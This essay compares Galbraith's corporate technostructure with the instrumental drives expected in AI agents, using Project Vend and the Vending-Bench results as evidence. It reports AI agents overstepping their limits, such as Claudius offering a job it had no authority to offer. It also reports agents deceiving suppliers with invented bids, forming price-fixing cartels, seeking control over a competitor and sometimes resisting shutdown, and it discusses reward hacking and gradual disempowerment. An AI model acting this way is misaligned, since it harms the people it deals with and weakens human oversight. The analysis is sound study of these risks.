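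### An AI in charge of a shop

If instrumental convergence is a strong force, it should show up in business, where having money and avoiding bankruptcy help with nearly any goal. Anthropic's *Project Vend* tested this on a very small scale in 2025. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a refrigerator of snacks in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. They instructed it in the prompt to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, so profit and survival were both assigned goals.

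The agent, which Anthropic nicknamed Claudius, pursued neither goal very well. When someone offered it $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid for them. Nearly all of its customers were Anthropic employees, and it gave them discounts. It announced that it would stop, but resumed within days. Anthropic blamed Claudius's training as a helpful assistant for making it too ready to please whoever was asking.

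Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that newer models and better tools made the shop mostly profitable later that year. Anthropic also expanded the business to New York and London in response to requests from employees there who felt left out.

Anthropic gave Claudius an AI boss called Seymour Cash, which urged it to "build the empire" and set a revenue target of $15,000 for the quarter. Baumol noticed a similar emphasis among managers, who talked first about sales when asked about business. But Anthropic had created Cash to set targets and put pressure on Claudius. Cash's conduct also didn't match its language, since it approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them.

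Neither agent tried to gain independence. Claudius once offered someone a security guard job at $10 an hour without the authority to do so, but dropped the idea when an employee objected. During a vote on what to name the AI boss, an employee convinced it, without any evidence, that a whole part of the company had backed one name. Claudius then confused naming the boss with choosing one and announced that a different employee had been elected chief executive, and the project's overseers had to take back control. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* talked a similar machine into giving away its entire stock. These agents resisted outsiders far too little, which is the opposite of what Galbraith described.

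Agents have been more ruthless in simulations. In an early one, *Vending-Bench* (2025), a Claude model that couldn't get its machine stocked declared the business closed, then protested about fees charged afterward. Models have improved a lot since. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was turning the initial $500 into about $15,500 on average. The agents are told to make as much money as they can, so their doing so is not evidence of instrumental convergence.

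How they get the money is more informative. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes how Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate his prices. In other simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Nobody had told it to seek control over anyone, so this is a case of an agent seeking power as a means to an assigned end.

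Other models given the same aim have behaved differently. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no power-seeking by Claude Opus 4.8, which made less money than its predecessors, though it still sometimes fixed prices. Its successor, Claude Opus 5, set a record at the time while inventing bids from rival suppliers, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that all three models deceived suppliers but none colluded with competitors. Dishonest bargaining is common among agents told to maximize money, much more so than attempts to dominate a competitor, which appear in some versions of the same company's models and not in others.

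A simulated supplier is easier to exploit than a real market. Late in 2026 Andon Labs let three of the strongest models choose and run real businesses, including same-day funeral programs and a Santa service (*Make Me a Million-Bench*). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that all 15 businesses started with $1,000 and lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89. It made no sales and spent only $65 per business on advertising. Three days is too short to judge whether a business could have grown, but an agent bent on growth would probably not have left about $900 of every $1,000 unspent.

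## The corporate goals and the AI drives matched one by one

Nobody seems to have published a goal-by-goal comparison of Galbraith's technostructure with the drives that Omohundro and Bostrom expect in AI agents, though a few writers have come close. The matching below therefore combines sources that mostly discuss one or the other.

### The nearest published comparisons

In *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Winner (1977) interpreted Galbraith in a way that closely resembles Bostrom's argument. On this reading, the technostructure's fundamental goal is autonomy. Its members are "not particularly power hungry", but they seek control because they can't run advanced technology well without it. If the specialists at one company didn't seek control, those at another would, so any "organized intelligence" with similar preparation would behave the same way in the same circumstances.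 Winner also quoted Galbraith's remark that autonomy is a necessity but the goals it serves "allow some range of choice". This is close to instrumental convergence, in which one means serves many possible ends.

Winner made the specialists sound more selfless than Galbraith did. Galbraith wrote that adaptation, the hope of bringing an organization's goals closer to one's own, "has much to do with the urge for power". Winner also asked whether the technostructure might hold its power only because wealthy owners allow it, within unstated limits.

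Galbraith also saw that his argument made reform difficult. If technology makes autonomy necessary, it is hard to see who could direct the technostructure toward other ends. He put his hope in scientists and educators, but by his own account most of them already served the corporations' goals, and the main exceptions were in fields like the classics. AI raises a similar problem, because any argument that capable agents will resist interference also counts against safety plans that depend on interfering with them.

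The computer scientist Kuipers (2012) argued in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* that a large corporation is already an artificial intelligent agent, since it has goals, makes plans and uses its resources to carry them out. He thought corporations had a survival drive because the ones that failed to protect their wealth had disappeared. A robot might have no such drive, because people design it. Kuipers attributed the survival drive to selection, while Omohundro derived it from reasoning and Galbraith mostly assumed it.

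Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, is more skeptical and concludes that corporations show some of the convergent strategies some of the time. Companies sometimes act as if they wanted to survive, and sometimes as if their executives were too lazy to compete. Their staff will not do everything possible to keep the company alive. A single employee can often see a better strategy than the one the company is following, which should rarely happen in a company that is good at pursuing a goal.

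Writers on AI often start from a company that maximizes profit, but Galbraith denied that mature corporations do this. Kuipers, for example, gave increasing shareholder value as the usual definition of a company's fundamental goal. He added in a footnote, which is close to Galbraith's own view, that this really means increasing the company's own assets, and that a company has to persuade shareholders to leave their money in it. Like the chess robot, a profit-maximizing company has one final goal, and everything else it seeks is a means to that goal. Galbraith's corporation has no single final goal, so we have to ask separately what each of its aims is for.

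### Survival

In Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments, each AI drive belongs to the agent itself and comes from reasoning about what would help its final goal. The drive has no fixed limit, and the agent stops only when going further would hinder that goal more than help it. The technostructure's goals are much less uniform in these respects.

| Goal in Galbraith | Nearest AI drive | What it does for the technostructure | Where it stops | What produces it |
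|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | Self-preservation | Keeps the specialists in charge of decisions | Roughly at the earnings floor | Galbraith assumes it; Kuipers credits selection |
| Autonomy | Freedom from interference | Lets the specialists decide well | When outsiders leave them alone | Reasoning about how groups decide, plus self-interest |
| Growth | Gaining resources | Brings promotion and pay, and prevents layoffs | Nowhere, as long as earnings stay above the floor | Mostly self-interest, with some loyalty |
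| Technical virtuosity | Better technology | Brings jobs, prestige and customers | Where it threatens the earnings floor | Mostly self-interest |
| Adaptation | The reverse of goal-content integrity | Moves the company's goals toward its members' own | No clear limit | Members' wish for influence |

One way to tell whether an agent wants survival as a means to some other goal is to propose replacing it with an equally good agent. Suppose someone plans to scrap the chess robot tonight and switch on an identical one tomorrow. If the robot cares only that games get won, and not which robot wins them, it has almost no reason to object. Galbraith's specialists would object, because a takeover like Gulf's can end their power even if oil production continues. So they seem to want survival more for themselves than as a means to producing oil.

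Corporations and machines also differ in how far they pursue safety. A technostructure turns to growth once its earnings are safely above the minimum it needs, but a machine with a single goal and no better use for its resources would keep using them for smaller and smaller gains in safety.

If Kuipers's explanation is right, survival is a real drive of the company, whatever its members want. But if selection favored companies that were good at surviving, old companies should die less often than young ones, and Daepp and colleagues found that they don't. They counted mergers as deaths, though, and shareholders welcomed many of those mergers, so the finding is only moderate evidence against his explanation.

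### Autonomy

Autonomy is the best match, because Galbraith argued that it helps groups make good decisions, whatever they produce. Bostrom did not list freedom from interference separately, but it follows from self-preservation and goal-content integrity, since people who can interfere with an agent can switch it off or change its goals.

The two arguments still differ about why interference is bad. Suppose the president of General Electric wants to cancel the toaster. If he shares his specialists' aim of selling good products but knows less than they do, he would get a worse result by his own standards. Galbraith's argument applies only to this case, and not to a president who knows everything the specialists know but wants the factory to make something else. The chess robot would resist in both cases, and it would gain nothing from explaining itself to a roboticist who understands it perfectly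 and still wants it off.

Real specialists might resist the well-informed president too, but to protect their jobs or power rather than the quality of the decision. An overseer who could quickly learn what the specialists know could therefore overrule them without doing the damage Galbraith feared. Better knowledge would help the roboticist predict the robot, but it wouldn't make the robot any less likely to resist being stopped.

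Galbraith's technostructure also has good reason not to want complete independence, because it relies on the state for trained workers, steady demand and military contracts. It wants the state to buy from it without supervising it. An AI agent might similarly depend on people for electricity and repairs, but it would have reason to tolerate them only while it needed them.

The match is much closer in theory than in observed behavior. Executives lobbied hard for laws against takeovers. AI agents have sometimes resisted shutdown, but there is little evidence that they seek lasting independence, and Claudius, the AI shopkeeper, gave in to nearly everyone.

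### Growth and technology

The corporate goal of growth resembles the AI drive to gain resources, but the two can conflict. The company in Baumol's model earns $1,000 if it sells 40 units and $900 if it sells 50. If the company had to earn at least $900, Galbraith's technostructure would sell 50, because higher output means more jobs and promotions. If the chess robot owned the company, it would sell 40 and spend the extra $100 on computers. It would sell 50 only if the extra customers brought in more money later.

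An agent that gathers resources as a means to another goal therefore behaves like the profit-maximizing company in economics textbooks. In Galbraith's corporation, by contrast, growth serves the organization first and everyone else after that, as his son put it in The Nation.

Executives' loyalty to their company doesn't make its goals match the AI drives any better. Galbraith quoted an executive vice president who said he had lost two wives to his job and would probably do so again. Money alone can hardly explain such devotion. But he no longer seems to want the company's success for the sake of anything else, whereas the AI drives are means to some further goal.

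Galbraith's point about contraction is a better match. Losing a few specialists may cripple the groups they worked in, so a company has reason to avoid shrinking. The chess robot would resist losing half its processors for much the same reason. But this explains only indirectly why a company would try to grow as fast as possible.

The New Republic's *Government and the Corporations* described the technostructure as satisficing to reduce risk and ensure survival. That is true of its attitude to profit but not to growth, which is the one goal Galbraith's corporation pursues without a set limit, as the robot does.

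The corporate goal of technical virtuosity matches the AI drive for better technology a little less closely than its name suggests. Bostrom expected agents to want better technology because they could do more with it. Galbraith's specialists want it partly for the jobs and prestige it brings, and he observed that a company can attract customers with innovation that is "real or simulated". A new tail fin, for example, may sell cars as well as a better engine does. An agent that wants technology only for what it can do would gain nothing from simulated innovation, unless it also had to attract customers.

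Corporations also show little interest in another drive on Bostrom's list, improving their own thinking. Arbital gives the example of internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on questions such as whether a product will be ready on time. Very few companies use them, perhaps because the results embarrass overconfident managers, though a company that only wanted to make good decisions would accept that.

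### Changing goals and keeping them

An expected-utility maximizer has a reason to refuse almost any change to its final goal, but Galbraith's specialists accept such changes when they join a company. Through identification, a new engineer replaces some of her own goals with the company's.

Adaptation fits the AI argument if we look at the individual's goals, but not if we look at the organization's. Galbraith's cabinet officer keeps his own goals and pursues them by changing the government's. The government's goals therefore change to suit its members, which is the opposite of goal-content integrity.

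Companies sometimes resist changes to their aims. Kuipers thought internal checks and balances usually stop even a founder from changing a company's priorities very much, and he cited Apple's firing of Steve Jobs in 1985. But Jobs returned in 1997 and overhauled the company, so those checks can't have been very strong. Kuipers also mentioned the founders of Craigslist, the classified-ads website, who took steps to protect its culture at the expense of eBay, a shareholder. A Delaware court ruled against them in 2010. The founders were defending their own goal against change, rather than one that belonged to a group of specialists.

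Galbraith applied the idea of adaptation to society as well as to the company. He thought the technostructure had persuaded the public to value the technostructure's autonomy under the name of private enterprise. People defended that autonomy by opposing interference with the market, although in his view the largest companies were no longer subject to the market. An AI agent could also gain from persuading people to share its goals, since they would then have less reason to interfere. But Galbraith thought companies also took on goals from society, whereas the chess robot would try to change other people's goals without letting them change its own.

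### Do corporations seek too much power?

Thorstad's three claims about AI agents can also be applied to corporations. Goal realization is clearly true of them, since money and freedom from interference would help a company make drugs, toasters or missiles.

The claim about goal pursuit is only partly true, because corporations differ in how much power they seek. Most companies try to earn enough to stay independent, and some have fought hard against takeovers. But the studies of manager-run companies and anti-takeover laws found little evidence that managers generally put growth first, and some managers seem to have preferred a quiet life. Galbraith himself saw no reason why any two corporations should rank their goals in exactly the same way. Corporations may therefore converge much less than Winner's "organized intelligence" suggests.

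Catastrophic goal pursuit means seeking permanent control over humanity's future. Hardly any company goes that far, although some have done great harm. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades influencing governments and public attitudes to protect their sales, which in Thorstad's terms is closer to robbing a bank than to taking over the world.

Arbital attributes much of this restraint to the fact that the gains go to the company while its staff bear personal risks. A bribe might bring a company $50 million, with a one in ten chance of discovery, which would cost the company $100 million in fines and send the executive who paid the bribe to prison. The company would gain about $40 million on average, but the executive might get a bonus of $200,000, which few people would accept for a 10 percent chance of prison. A company also faces governments, trading partners and rivals of similar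 size, all made up of people who think about as fast as its own staff.

Employees may also refuse for moral reasons, as Thorstad would refuse to rob a bank. Kuipers doubted that a corporation could feel shame or guilt, but hoped it could rely on the consciences of the people inside it. These restraints would be weaker in a corporation without such people.

### Replacing the specialists with AI agents

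Suppose Ford replaced all its specialists, from the metallurgist to the market researchers, with AI agents that have no pay or careers. Comparing this company with the one Galbraith described shows which of the technostructure's goals depended on its members' private interests.

Autonomy would probably remain. The president still couldn't check a decision that combined several kinds of expertise without using other AI agents. That would be quicker and cheaper than the duplicate staff Galbraith would have needed at the price-control office, but the president would then be relying on those agents. Competition would also discourage him from stepping in. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect companies that insist on close human oversight to fall behind those that hand decisions to AI. The agents could therefore gain a great deal of autonomy even if none of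 them wanted it.

AI agents would also need a minimum level of earnings, to pay for computing power. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new legal entity, the "A-corp", which people would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. The aim is to give courts something to punish when an AI does harm. The proposal relies on instrumental convergence, since an agent that needs money and computing power for its goals has a reason to avoid fines, even if it doesn't care about the law.

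An A-corp would separate ownership from control by design. Arbel and colleagues expect its goals to match those of its top AI managers, just as Galbraith expected a mature corporation's goals to reflect those of its technostructure. But they expect the AI managers to defend those goals much more strictly. An AI manager would share control only with agents whose goals it trusted, and would test and audit the rest. A-corps that did this badly would waste their resources and fail. Something like goal-content integrity would largely replace adaptation, at least for junior agents.

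So far this is only a prediction. One reason to doubt it is that there is only weak evidence that selection makes ordinary companies better at surviving. Another is that current AI agents are not very good at supervising one another. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared single AI agents with teams of agents on 12 tasks. In ten of them, an AI consulting firm with managers, specialists and interns wrote business proposals for situations based on cases American regulators had brought against companies. The teams did better at the client's business goals but followed the developer's ethical guidelines less closely.

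With Claude Opus 4.1, a single agent's proposals for expanding a social media company averaged 6.53 on a seven-point ethics scale, and a team's averaged 3.41. For a company that wanted to sell more painkillers, the scores were 5.16 and 3.42. Single agents refused more often, but about 78 percent of the overall gap remained after the researchers left out refusals. Simply adding reviewers to the teams did not close the gap. Shen and colleagues tested five models, all older ones by late 2026, and don't claim that every model shows this gap.

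Their explanation is that each agent worked on a narrow part of the problem and lost sight of ethical limits that applied to the whole. Galbraith had noticed the same narrowing among people in company departments. The results from the AI teams suggest that dividing up the work can be enough to cause it, even without careers or pay. But the agents were pursuing a goal the client had given them, so the experiment doesn't show that an AI company would develop goals of its own.

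If AI agents replaced the technostructure, most of the reasons for pursuing growth would disappear. Nobody would be hoping for promotion, and shrinking would do the company little harm. Galbraith observed in a footnote that a technostructure, unlike machinery, disintegrates if the company doesn't keep it fully employed. AI agents are more like machinery in this respect, because a company could switch off half of them when orders fell and restart them a year later with their skills intact.

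That would leave growth as a means. If the owners told the agents to make money, the agents would expand whenever that was profitable. Training might also accidentally lead agents to pursue growth for its own sake. Thorstad mentions an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. In places with plenty of keys, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. An AI manager that had often been rewarded for raising sales might come to pursue sales in the same way. Thorstad thinks this kind of mistake is much less likely in systems that understand language, since they can explain why it makes no sense to collect keys without opening the chests.

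Another question is what would take the place of pay for AI agents. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models companies whose AI agents value profit, perhaps because revenue pays for their computing power, but also value a "proxy score" that is useless to the owner. An agent might earn this score by passing a test without doing the work the test was meant to measure. The agent divides its computing capacity between useful work and raising its score, and each additional unit it diverts raises the score by less than the last.

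When useful work becomes more profitable, such an agent diverts less capacity, whereas Galbraith's technostructure can divert more. In a simplified example, an agent has 10 units of capacity, and each unit of useful work earns $2. If it has already diverted b units, diverting slightly more raises its score at a rate of 12/(1 + b) points per unit, and it values a point as much as a dollar. It diverts 5 units, because at that point the rate is 12/6 = 2, which equals the earnings it gives up. If useful work earns $4 a unit, it diverts only 2. Now suppose a technostructure with the same capacity only has to earn $8 to keep outsiders away. At $2 a unit, it needs 4 units of useful work and can use the other 6 as it likes. At $4 a unit, it needs only 2, which leaves 8.

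Higher profits therefore make Pinter's agent work harder for the owner but leave Galbraith's technostructure freer to ignore him. Pinter expects market prices to restrain AI agents partly through the first effect, because diversion lowers wages and so makes the remaining useful work more profitable. That restraint would not work in the same way on agents that cared only about staying above a floor. An AI has no salary to determine which kind of agent it is, so that would depend on its training and instructions.

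The effects outside the company could be larger. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people tolerably well partly because they depend on people. About 60 percent of American national income goes to pay for labor, and workers spend much of it on things they want. Governments need people to pay taxes and soldiers to obey orders. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. If AI did most of the work, companies and governments could keep growing without keeping people well off, even if each AI agent followed its instructions exactly.

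An organization can depend entirely on human labor and still treat people badly, as slave plantations did. A company that needs its engineers' best efforts has to offer them a purpose they can believe in, since compulsion rarely wins loyalty. But this is a weak safeguard. Galbraith observed that people who design better triggers for nuclear warheads can believe they are serving freedom.

Some AI agents in Shen and colleagues' consulting firm also refused, and the other agents stopped emailing them and finished the proposal without them. A company can exclude a human employee in the same way, but a metallurgist who is hard to replace has some power to stop a project. An AI metallurgist has much less if the company can start another copy with different instructions.

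*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume AI will advance uninterrupted while people lose influence. People who were losing their incomes might well vote to interrupt it. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to sway governments and public opinion against such limits, which is close to what Galbraith said about the technostructure. Neither outcome is certain, but an AI company could contribute to disempowerment even if none of its agents wanted power for itself.

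### Reassurance and alarm

Arbital argues that AI could differ from corporations in the ways that matter most. It therefore rejects the reassurance some people take from the fact that society has lived with corporations, which are also powerful artificial agents, for more than a century. A company can put thousands of people on a problem, but this helps only with work they can divide. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one engineer could. If a company the size of Microsoft had tried to play the board game Go in 2010, it would probably have done little better than its best player.

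AISafety.info makes the same point using Bostrom's distinction between groups that can do more, minds that think faster and minds that think better. Ten thousand average physicists would probably not have discovered general relativity, and no number of programmers could write an operating system in a minute. An AI system might one day have all three advantages.

Other people use the comparison to argue that corporations are the real danger and that worrying about AI is a distraction. Arbital objects that this changes the subject, unless they first show that advanced AI is harmless or very unlikely. Kuipers came close to this mistake when he called the risk of a robot takeover very small and moved on to corporations without arguing much about robots.

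Arbital's comparison is somewhat lopsided, though, because it sets real corporations beside an imaginary AI with the goal of turning everything into paperclips and the ability to do it. The agents that researchers have tested so far are much less single-minded. Arbital also treats corporations and AI systems as separate things, but Kuipers imagined a corporation, perhaps in finance, with no human workers or even shareholders. It would have a corporation's wealth and legal rights, and its AI staff could copy themselves and think much faster than people, so it would make little sense to ask whether the corporation or the AI was the real danger.
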